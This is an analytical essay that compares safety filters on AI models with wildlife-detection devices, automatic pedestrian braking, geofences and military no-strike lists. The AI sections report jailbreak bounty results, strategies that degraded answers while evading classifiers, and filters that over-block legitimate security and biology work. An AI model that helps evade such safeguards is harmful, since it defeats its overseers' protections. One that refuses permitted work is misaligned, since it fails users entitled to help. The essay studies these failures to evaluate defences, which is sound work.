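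The 4.4% success rate reported for the 2025 filters is close to a miss rate, since it is the share of attacks that got past them, but it depends on which attacks the testers chose. It doesn't measure the share of harmful requests that pass in ordinary use. Measuring that would require finding the harmful requests that the filters allowed.

The differences between the systems are also less certain than they look in the table. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none, so the final system's result could be partly luck. The bounty rules and the questions changed during the study, and the filters protected different Claude models. On the other hand, the final system's one failure took 30 hours to find, and someone found one faster in every earlier system.

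No attacker in the bounty programme found a strategy that made the two-stage cascade answer all eight questions in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme found strategies that worked on most questions, but finding them needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

Getting past a filter can make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two evasion strategies on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, 49% with one strategy and 32.3% with the other. An answer that the filter misses may therefore do less harm than one from an unfiltered model. The researchers were not very reassured, because the large difference between the two strategies suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

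When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came from something other than the exchange classifier and the probe, perhaps retraining or a different threshold. The probe system refuses slightly more than the cascade before it, but it costs much less to run and may fail less often.

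### What legitimate users lose

The small refusal rate of 0.05% was for a filter covering a narrow set of weapons topics in January 2026. Anthropic has since released more capable models with much broader filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two versions of one model in June. Fable is open to everyone and has strong filters on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is limited to approved users and has some of those filters lifted. Anthropic set Fable's filters conservatively and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

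The 5% and the 0.05% are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests. If a filter stopped 0.05% of requests at random, it would interrupt 4.9% of 100-request sessions. But users noticed the difference. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complaining that Fable refused even to read a blog post.

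Anthropic later published a list of what Fable's cybersecurity filter should block. The list includes ransomware, other malicious software and code that exploits a known weakness, but also penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. The filter should allow secure programming, debugging and the analysis of past attacks. Activities that mostly help defenders, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, fall in between. Anthropic would like to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction of them as a "safety margin".

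Many of these blocks are false alarms that a better classifier could not remove. A penetration tester has the system owner's permission and a criminal doesn't, but both may send the same request, so a classifier can't distinguish them from the text alone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the alternative of checking the user instead of the request. Organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

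Biology has the same problem. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of a snake's venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier and cut biology blocks by about 85% in its own tests. People could then ask about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Fable was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and risky research content, but didn't report how often it missed such content.

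A blocked user still gets an answer from a weaker Claude model. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would if the user were refused outright, which justifies a lower threshold under the cost formula. The fallback answer helps a student more than a drug researcher, who may need the abilities that the weaker model lacks.

The filters have since become less obstructive. In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, despite a wider safety margin, which it added because the new model was better at cyberattacks. For November, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration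 testing and most biology research.

Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The fall in blocks is consistent with that, but a looser threshold or a change in what people ask could also explain it. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the old and new safeguards' recall on the same harmful requests.

Recall figures do exist for particular attacks. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier stops one technique "in over 99% of cases". That technique had led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic returned the models to service in July with the new classifier in place. The figure is encouraging, but it covers an attack the developers already knew about and is very little evidence of how well the classifier would stop a new one.

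### Published guard models

Anybody can download and test open guard models, so more is known about their errors. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares many of them with its own model, LR-Guard, on three public sets of prompts. It reports the *F1 score*, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A perfect classifier scores 100%.

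| Guard model | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 77.3 | 76.8 | not given |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 83.1 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| LR-Guard, trained on AEGIS2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| LR-Guard, trained on WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| LR-Guard, trained on ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

LR-Guard scores 6 to 15 points lower on the same prompts when it is trained on data from a different source instead of the prompts' own source. This fits the earlier evidence that guards do worse on unfamiliar data.

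A guard with an F1 score of 89 could have 89% precision and 89% recall. On a test set that was half harmful, it would miss 11% of harmful prompts and block 11% of harmless ones, about 220 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's probe system refuses. A more permissive guard with 99% precision and 81% recall would have the same F1 score. On the same test set, it would miss 19% of harmful prompts and block about 0.8% of harmless ones, which is still 16 times the share that Anthropic's system refuses.

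This doesn't show that Anthropic's filter is 16 or 220 times better, because public test sets contain many borderline prompts. Most real requests are nowhere near the boundary, so almost any filter would raise fewer false alarms on real traffic. The public sets also cover broad kinds of harm, such as insults, on which people often disagree. Synthetic tests can make a filter look better than it is. For example, while working on a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, Anthropic found that real conversations often fell into grey areas that its synthetic data had not captured. A fair comparison would run both kinds of filter on the same requests, with thresholds set to stop the same share of harmless ones.

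### What a second filter adds

Developers rarely rely on one filter. By May 2025, Anthropic was combining classifiers that block in real time with more powerful ones that scan for attacks afterwards. The extra layer helps less if it misses the same requests as the first.

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, and either one can block a request. If their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. If they miss exactly the same requests, 10% do, and the second filter adds nothing. In general, if each filter has a miss rate *m* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that gets past both is

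*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, the pair lets 3.7% through when the correlation between their errors is 0.3 and 5.5% when it is 0.5, so a modest overlap removes much of the benefit of a second filter. The pair also raises more false alarms. If each filter stops 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they stop almost 2%. A cascade blocks a request only if both stages flag it. With the same two filters and independent errors, a strict cascade would stop only 0.01% of harmless requests but miss 19% of harmful ones.

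Cunningham and colleagues compared how a probe and two separate classifiers ranked, by suspicion, about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. The two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the better classifier's. Averaging the scores of the probe and the better classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two classifiers' scores helped only a little. A likely reason is that the probe works from Claude's internal computations and the classifiers from the text.

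The study measured how closely the filters agree in ranking, but the formula uses the correlation between their misses, which depends on the threshold. The researchers also chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges they used to test it, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. Finally, the attacks came from an existing collection, whereas an attacker who faces both filters keeps searching until something passes both. The attacks that matter most are therefore the ones that both filters miss.

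In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues use a short added instruction to have Claude assess the safety of the conversation after each answer and give it a priority for human review. On Fable 5, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. That false-alarm rate would be high for a filter that blocks answers, but here an alarm leads only to further checks.

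Since June, self-assessment has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found, so the methods don't all miss the same cases. But the 78% recall was measured against another classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both classifiers missed.

A filter that reads only one exchange at a time may pass every step of a harmful project if each step looks innocent, and so may a second filter that reads the same exchange. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes a layer that looks for misuse spread across many requests, which Anthropic opened for public testing in November. It is meant for business customers whose conversations stay in their own cloud storage and aren't kept by Anthropic.

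Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to recognising harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many had not been screened well enough to stop even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic worries about. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logs that might have revealed the problem.

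## How well do machines in the field spare protected animals and people?

Machines that watch for animals are easier to check than filters on AI models, because a photograph usually shows what the animal was. Wind turbines controlled by IdentiFlight's cameras keep spinning unless the system recognises an eagle, and cars that brake for pedestrians drive on unless the system recognises a person. The Felixer cat trap, by contrast, does not fire unless it recognises a cat.

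### Eagles and ravens in California

For a year from June 2018, two IdentiFlight towers at the Manzana wind farm in California recorded passing birds about once a second. Duerr and colleagues compared the software's labels with biologists' judgements for some 610,000 records, of which 7.2% showed eagles. The software correctly labelled 77% of the eagle records and 85% of the non-eagle records. Because non-eagle records were far more common, only 29% of the records it labelled "eagle" showed one.

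The averages conceal large swings. The table, calculated from the study's counts, divides the year by changes to the equipment.

| Period | Eagles' share of records | Eagle records mislabelled | Other records labelled "eagle" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 6.5% | 9% | 15% | 30% |
| Neural network added | 7.2% | 31% | 4% | 55% |
| Lens fault | 9.4% | 35% | 9% | 44% |
| Lens repaired, network partly overridden | 9.9% | 16% | 23% | 29% |
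| Network upgraded, override removed | 2.1% | 10% | 16% | 11% |

(The study's text swaps two averages. Across the five periods, the software mislabelled 20% of eagle records and 13% of the others, not the reverse.)

The original software compared measured features, such as wingspan and colour, with a table of known species. Its makers added a neural network mainly to stop it mistaking ravens for eagles. False identifications fell from 15% to 4%, but the share of eagle records that the software mislabelled more than tripled. An override meant to correctly label those eagles then raised false identifications to 23%. After all the changes, the system was about as accurate as the original.

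Error rates rose less during the lens fault than after the first software change. Failed seals left an oily film over the cameras for about four months, and both error rates rose by only three or four percentage points. The periods also fell in different seasons, with different birds and light, so the equipment may not account for all of these differences.

The error rates were almost the same in the first and last periods, but precision fell from 30% to 11% because the base rate, eagles' share of the records, fell by two-thirds.

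The rule for ordering a stop was much the same as in Wyoming, except that it allowed a bird a minute instead of ten seconds to reach the blades. The system issued 850 stop orders for eagles and 5,439 for other things, mostly ravens. Most of the orders for eagles were unnecessary too, because in 764 of the 850 the eagle stayed more than 100 metres from the space swept by the blades. The eagle entered that space in only 13.

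The false alarms would have stopped turbines for only 301 hours in total, or about 0.2% of the year's running time for the 21 turbines involved, and caused some wear from stopping and starting. But because the orders were only virtual, the study could not measure how many eagles the system would save. Birds might also have behaved differently around turbines that were stopping.

The 77% also doesn't measure how many eagles would have been in danger. The system made about 11 records of each track, so an eagle mislabelled in one photograph could still trigger a stop a second later. But a correct label can come too late. Manzana's turbines take about a minute to stop, compared with as little as 20 seconds at the Wyoming farm where IdentiFlight controlled real turbines.

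### How many eagles did the cameras save in Wyoming?

The first study of eagle deaths at the Wyoming farm, published in 2021, reported that IdentiFlight had reduced them by 82%, with an uncertainty interval of 75% to 89%. Huso and Dalthorp (2023), two researchers at the US Geological Survey, disputed this in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*. They estimated a 50% reduction, with an interval from an 89% reduction to a 159% increase, so their analysis could not rule out that deaths had more than doubled.

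They objected that the original study compared the average of four years before the cameras with a single year after, and ignored yearly variation in deaths. They also objected that it drew a causal conclusion from one farm and left out seven of 42 reported deaths without a clear reason. Finally, the study used a neighbouring farm as a comparison, assuming that deaths at the first farm would have changed exactly as they did at the neighbour if there had been no cameras. They objected that the size of the neighbour's change depended heavily on the date chosen to separate "before" from "after".

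The original team had already revised its estimate before this critique appeared. McClure, Rolek, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment*, added newer data, dropped the months when the system was only partly running, and examined the yearly fluctuations. They estimated a reduction of 85%, with an interval of 12% to 100%. This estimate was close to the earlier one, but its interval was about six times as wide.

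Their estimate still relies on the comparison farm. Deaths fell by 2.85 eagles a year at the farm with cameras and rose by 2.26 a year at the comparison farm, so that rise accounts for nearly half of the apparent benefit. McClure and colleagues put the chance that deaths fell relative to the comparison farm at 97%. The cameras therefore probably saved eagles, but they could have prevented anywhere from about an eighth of the deaths to nearly all of them. Huso and Dalthorp think that settling the question would take several more years of data from several farms.

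### Armed traps in the desert

The Felixer's first results were much better. In *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020) placed 20 armed Felixers in a fenced paddock in the South Australian desert for six weeks. The devices fired on 33 of 43 passes by cats and on none of 1,024 other passes. The estimated number of cats in the paddock fell from 48 to 17.

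But many of the 1,024 passes were easy cases. They included 201 by vehicles, 30 by people and 246 that the researchers could not identify. Another 358 were by birds, mostly at two devices where small birds repeatedly stood in front of the sensors. The only native mammal that passed often was the burrowing bettong, a small relative of the kangaroo, with 165 passes. The devices never fired at a bettong, which is compatible with a true firing rate of up to 1.8% per pass, at 95% confidence.

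Felixers did fire at some wrong targets in a longer trial in the New South Wales desert. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which ran up to nine devices at a time over 30 months. Out of 17,425 recorded events, the Felixers fired 11 times at something other than a cat or fox: nine kangaroos, a bilby (a long-eared marsupial) and a tumbleweed. The paper reports this as 99.93% target specificity, but that figure counts thousands of passes by vehicles, mice and windblown debris. For red kangaroos alone, the Felixers fired on eight of 1,191 passes, or about 0.7%.

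All nine kangaroos were moving slowly on all fours, so their bodies broke both of the beams that a cat would break. The bilby was shot after staff had smoothed the ground in front of the device to look for tracks, and this changed the surface below the sensors.

In the trial, the stricter setting also spared more kangaroos but let more cats pass. The Felixers fired on 20–23% of cat passes and 0.4% of kangaroo passes on the "conservative" setting, compared with 40–43% and 2.3% on the "standard" setting. Switching from conservative to standard roughly doubled the rate of shots at cats and multiplied the rate at kangaroos by more than five, though the kangaroo figures are based on only nine shots.

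A newer model with a camera and image-recognition software fired at cats on 44% of their passes and never fired at another animal. But it was in use for only about 600 nights. At the older models' rate, it would have fired an average of 1.4 mistaken shots in that time, with about a one in four chance of firing none.

### Why devils looked like cats and quolls did not

Tasmania was a harder test, because it has native predators about the size of a cat. Rickards and colleagues set the Felixers to take photographs instead of firing, and recorded 4,376 passes by identifiable animals, mostly in the wild and in two Tasmanian wildlife parks. The table shows the share of passes on which the device would have fired.

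| Animal | Passes | Classified as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Feral cat | not given here | 48% |
| Tasmanian devil | 528 | 23.1% |
| Common wombat | 25 | 12% |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 45 | 6.7% |
| Tasmanian pademelon (a small wallaby) | 329 | 1.8% |
| Bennett's wallaby | 896 | about 1% |
| Spotted-tailed quoll | 507 | 0.2% |
| Eastern quoll | 154 | 0% |

The researchers had expected quolls, spotted marsupial predators, to be at high risk because they resemble cats in size and shape. But the Felixer's laser rules test only size, legs and gait. One rule is that an animal must not block the bottom beam for longer than a walking cat's legs would.

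A spotted-tailed quoll weighs about as much as a cat but has shorter legs, so its body probably blocks the bottom beam for too long to count as a target. An eastern quoll is so small that it would probably block the bottom beam and reach only one of the two beams that a target has to break. Most quolls also ran past with their legs bunched together or stretched far apart, whereas the cats usually walked. A devil is close enough to a cat in size, shape and gait to satisfy all the classifier's rules, which therefore measured resemblance to a cat differently from how the researchers judged it.

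At these rates, a Felixer would fire at more devils than cats wherever devils passed it more than about twice as often as cats did. A devil's risk also grows with repeated visits. If passes were independent, a devil that passed five times would have a 73% chance of being shot at least once, compared with 96% for a cat. Few devils may pass that often, since only two of 38 individually recognised wild devils appeared more than once. More devices in an area would increase the number of encounters.

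A shot need not be fatal, and the danger depends on the species. Each cartridge contains 8 milligrams of the poison 1080. The dose that kills half of devils is 4.2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so one cartridge holds that dose for a devil weighing only 1.9 kilograms. Eastern grey kangaroos are far more sensitive. Their equivalent dose is 0.29 milligrams per kilogram, so one cartridge holds enough for a kangaroo weighing about 28 kilograms. The Felixer misclassified kangaroos as cats less often than it did devils, but each mistake could be deadlier. The risk also depends on whether the animal licks off the gel, which the trial could not test. A smaller dose can still cause seizures or leave a devil unable to defend itself.

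According to the project page for Cradle Coast Authority's *Improving Felixer cat control technology for use in Tasmanian Devil habitat*, Felixers cannot currently be used on mainland Tasmania. The project, planned for 2024 to 2026, is training the image-recognition software to recognise devils as animals to spare. If it succeeds, the devils' safety will depend partly on the software recognising them, much as eagles' safety does at a wind farm.

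Reardon-Smith (2025), in *The bush turkey among the cats*, reports that Felixers outside the desert have also fired on koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. Rangers and ecologists now generally run the newer model in camera-only mode for several months at each new site, and arm it once it has stopped mistaking local animals for cats. In a tropical rainforest, one ranger levelled the ground and laid artificial grass to keep mud off the sensors. Australian Wildlife Conservancy, which helped to develop the image-recognition cameras, says that training them on local species has reduced mistaken detections to "almost zero".

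### What each default costs

The Felixer would have fired on 23% of devil passes, and IdentiFlight mislabelled 23% of eagle records. The match is a coincidence, since the first figure is a share of passes and the second is a share of photographs taken a second apart. The more important difference is in which animals the machines put at risk. A Felixer endangers only animals that resemble a cat, so its default to stop worked very well in deserts with few such animals and poorly in Tasmania.

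The effect of a breakdown also depends on the machine. In the New South Wales trial, the three Felixer models were out of order for an average of 15–18% of the nights they were available. A Felixer that is switched off does not directly harm wildlife, but when an eagle camera fails, the turbines keep turning unless the operator has arranged for them to stop.

The Felixer's caution also harms some of the animals it is meant to protect. In *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats*, Page estimates that the average feral cat kills about two animals a day. In New South Wales, the Felixers did not fire on about three quarters of cat passes, and some of the cats spared by these false alarms will have gone on to kill native animals.

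Cats that pass the device unharmed usually pass it again, and at least three of those in South Australia were shot on a later pass. But the outcomes of a cat's passes aren't always independent. In a fenced reserve in New South Wales, the Felixers failed to fire at a small young cat that had got in on its first six passes, possibly because the sensors were set too high for its body. One fired on the seventh.

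The Felixer allows a fair comparison between a goal and a constraint, because the same classification decides whether it fires at a cat and whether it spares another animal. In Tasmania, it recognised cats on only about half of their passes, which is tolerable because the device can wait for a cat to return. It also fired on a quarter of passes by Tasmanian devils, which is not tolerable for a protected animal, even though this error rate is lower.

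### Braking for pedestrians

Many cars now brake automatically if their sensors detect a pedestrian ahead and the driver doesn't react. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, reports that cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but that there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's summary of the same research adds that there was also no difference at 50 miles per hour or more.

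Pedestrian automatic emergency braking is most needed in the dark, when nearly three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen (Kidd and Spivey, 2025, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*). An average over all crashes therefore overstates how well these systems prevent deaths.

Kidd and Spivey tested whether better lighting and brighter clothing would help. They drove three 2023 cars at 25 miles per hour towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers recognise the movement of a person. The table shows how much the cars slowed before impact, on average, with their headlights dipped, where 100% means the car stopped in time.

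| Car and street lighting | Black clothes | White clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester, none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

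(Twenty lux is the level of lighting that the US government recommends for crosswalks.)

The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for a dummy wearing reflective strips, even under lighting in which they braked for one dressed entirely in black. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected the strips as separate pieces instead of a human shape. As with the quolls, the classifier relied on different features than people do, but here the difference endangered those the system was supposed to protect. Road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips, though usually on bright fabric, which this experiment did not test.

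The Subaru hit the dummy in one of 53 runs, compared with 84% of runs for the Honda and 88% for the Mazda. Equipment already on sale could therefore avoid the dummy almost every time in these tests. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) concludes that some manufacturers need to adjust their systems. The experiment covered only three cars, with at most three runs in each condition, so it can't show how common the fault is.

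Newer cars do better in the dark. *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, tested four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years. At 25 miles per hour, they avoided a pedestrian dummy in 60% of night-time runs, while the cars in a matching 2019 test never did. When the dummy wore a road worker's high-visibility clothing, the cars avoided it in 95% of daytime runs. At night, the same clothing helped some cars but made others fail to detect the dummy at all.

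Kidd and Spivey warn that manufacturers may be designing their systems too narrowly around the standard dummies used in the tests. Both the clothing experiment and AAA's test used only adult-sized dummies walking straight across the road, so neither measured detection rates for children or wheelchair users. A system that brakes reliably for an adult dummy could still miss these people more often.

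## How reliable are exclusion zones and lists of protected places?

An exclusion zone relies on a map instead of perception. A drone with a *geofence*, a mapped boundary it is programmed not to cross, doesn't need to recognise an airport to avoid it, so bad light and unusual buildings don't matter. But a zone can fail if the map or the drone's positioning is wrong, or if harm that starts outside the zone spreads into it.

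Position errors are the easiest to deal with because a designer can widen the zone, though this doesn't help if a protected place is missing from the map. Suppose a drone's estimate of its distance from a boundary has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres. If the drone turns back when it seems to be on the boundary, it has already crossed in half of all cases. If it turns back 10 metres early, it has crossed in 2.3% of cases, and at 15 metres in 0.13%. This buffer works like a classifier's threshold, since widening it reduces misses but adds false alarms.

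### From barrier to warning

Until January 2025, drones made by the Chinese company DJI would not fly into certain zones in the United States, such as those around major airports. Even pilots with permission to fly there had to ask DJI to unlock the zone. DJI then replaced its own zones with data from the Federal Aviation Administration and turned the block into a warning that the pilot can dismiss. The company argued that operators are responsible for their flights. The drones no longer wrongly block authorised pilots, but a careless pilot can now ignore a correct warning. It is unclear whether the change has led to more incursions.

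The old barrier could fail too. Four days before DJI announced the change, one of its drones hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and made a hole in the wing. The authorities had closed the airspace because of a wildfire that had started two days earlier. The pilot's lawyers said he had relied on the drone's geofence and it had failed. Temporary closures are hard to include in any map because somebody has to add them within hours and the update has to reach every machine.

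### Watching for whales

Ships that survey the rock under the seabed fire compressed-air guns loud enough to injure whales. Many regulators therefore require someone to watch for whales in a zone around the guns, often 500 metres in radius. The zone moves with the ship and matters only when a whale is inside it, so this protection still depends on recognising whales, which is usually done by people with binoculars.

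Deep-diving whales are hard to see. Barlow (1999), in *Trackline Detection Probability for Long-Diving Whales*, estimated that observers on research ships detect 23% of Cuvier's beaked whales directly on the ship's course and 45% of a related group of beaked whales, compared with 87% of sperm whales in earlier work. Research ships use strong binoculars and choose calm seas. Barlow and Gisiner (2006), in *Mitigating, Monitoring and Assessing the Effects of Anthropogenic Sound on Beaked Whales*, estimated that the watch on a working survey ship detects fewer than 2% of beaked whales, even directly in the ship's path.

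British guidelines require observers to search for 30 minutes before the airguns start, or 60 minutes in water deeper than 200 metres. Cuvier's beaked whales commonly dive for about an hour, so one can be underwater for the whole search. Underwater microphones help because beaked whales click while they hunt at depth, but they can't detect a silent whale. The same guidelines do not require a ship to stop firing if a whale enters the zone after the guns have started, though many American permits do.

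Harm can also extend far beyond an exclusion zone. Brandt and colleagues (2011) used underwater recorders to monitor harbour porpoises while foundations for a Danish wind farm were driven into the seabed. Porpoise activity fell at distances of up to about 18 kilometres. A 500-metre zone may prevent hearing injuries, but it doesn't prevent disturbance at those distances.

### No-strike lists

Armed forces keep *no-strike lists* of places they must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to the official findings, which CIA director George Tenet explained to Congress that July, the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. Intelligence officers had its street address and estimated its position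 from house numbers on parallel streets, a method far too rough for aiming bombs. Reviewers then checked the position against databases of protected sites, which still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. China did not accept this explanation.

According to the American account, the disaster required both an error in the goal, the wrong coordinates for the arms agency, and an error in the constraint, an outdated entry for the embassy. The outdated entry would have done no harm if the coordinates had been right, and an up-to-date entry would have allowed the check to catch the wrong coordinates. Checking several databases added no protection because none of them had the embassy's current location.

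The share of entries that are out of date depends on how quickly places change and how often analysts recheck them. If 1% of sites change their use each year and analysts recheck each site every ten years, about 5% of the entries are wrong at any given time, or about 500 on a list of 10,000 sites. Checking every site yearly would reduce that to about 50.

Correctly listing a hospital as protected isn't enough if nobody checks the list in time. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) discusses the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and attacks on hospitals in Yemen by the Saudi-led coalition. The hospitals had reported their positions and displayed a red crescent, and they were on no-strike lists. Most of the attacks in Yemen were against targets chosen at short notice, and the one in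 Afghanistan was in defence of troops on the ground. Checks designed for planned attacks may not work when decisions are made that quickly.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The strike killed at least 157 people, most of them students, according to Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*

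The American government has been slow to explain the strike. In July, Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) on calls in Congress for the results of the military's investigation. Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said leaders had not yet ordered a standard review of the intelligence.

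The fullest account comes from officials who described the unpublished investigation to American journalists in September. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting, reports that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. American records had classified the site as military for years, although commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. At the time of the report, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

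According to the officials, some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Maven is software from the company Palantir that brings together battlefield intelligence. This alleged role for AI is narrower than some headlines suggest. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If both accounts are right, the staff relied on Maven for a constraint check that nobody had built into it.

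Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, attributes these findings to a Bloomberg investigation. The headline overstates the findings, which also include staffing cuts. *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle*, an opinion article in Global Security Review, describes outdated intelligence as a likelier cause than AI and notes that people still checked the strike against satellite imagery. The reported findings do not establish whether Maven chose the school as a target or whether the school was on a no-strike list.

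As in Belgrade, the reported failure involved a record that had not been updated after a building's use changed. At Minab, somebody had found the error almost seven years earlier. A better image classifier might have spotted the football pitch, but connecting the two databases would also have revealed the error.

### A weapon that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose putting a last check in the weapon itself. With their "minimally-just" AI, people would choose the target and the software could only call off the attack. It would do so if it unexpectedly found a protected symbol such as a red cross, a protected place, or a person surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. The software would be a constraint classifier that lets the attack proceed by default.

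Galliott and Scholz compare this with the "ethical governor" designed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, which tests each proposed attack against the laws of war and the military's own rules. The governor must therefore judge proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. Galliott and Scholz hold that a short list of forbidden targets needs much less interpretation than a full account of what is permitted. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that software can recognise a red cross more reliably than a tank.

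The weapon could protect only what it recognises, and most protected people and buildings carry no emblem. Suppose that planners wrongly select 100 protected sites as targets. Twenty display an emblem, the weapon's sensors can see it at half of those, and the software recognises nine of those ten emblems. The weapon would then call off nine of the 100 attacks, and perfect recognition software would raise this only to ten. A reliable list of hospitals and schools stored in the weapon could prevent more of these attacks, but it would have the weaknesses of any other list.

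Galliott and Scholz could reply that calling off nine attacks is a clear gain, because the other 91 would have happened anyway. That is right as long as planners stay as careful as before. But if planners relied on the weapon to catch their mistakes and wrongly selected 110 sites instead of 100, it would call off about ten attacks and 100 would still go ahead, eliminating the benefit. The reports about Maven suggest that such reliance is a real danger.

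Emblems can also be hard to see. Devitt and colleagues note that dust, cloud and darkness can hide a red cross, and that its colour may not show on the infrared sensors many aircraft use. In April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven aid workers in a convoy marked with the logo of the charity World Central Kitchen. The Israeli military said the logos were not visible on the drone's camera at night.

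An enemy might paint a red cross on an ammunition store to prevent a lawful attack, and this deception is a war crime in some circumstances. Galliott and Scholz answer that the weapon would react only to an *unexpected* emblem. If planners already know about the false cross, perhaps after checking with the Red Cross, they can authorise the attack in advance. But planners who wrongly believe that a real hospital is a disguised base could authorise an attack on it in the same way.

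An enemy could also alter an emblem so that people still recognise it but software doesn't. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz discuss, markings that looked like wear made a classifier misclassify stop signs as speed-limit signs every time. They are reassured by a second experiment, in which software that first had to find the sign in a scene identified it correctly every time. But Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then made stickers that hid a stop sign from that kind of software in most frames of a video. The weapon would therefore face deliberate attempts to make it spare a lawful target or attack a protected one.

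### What the law requires

The law of war sets its own default for uncertain cases. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers, when in doubt, to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that schools, houses and other buildings normally used by civilians are not serving a military purpose. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it added a similar presumption to its military manual in 2023.

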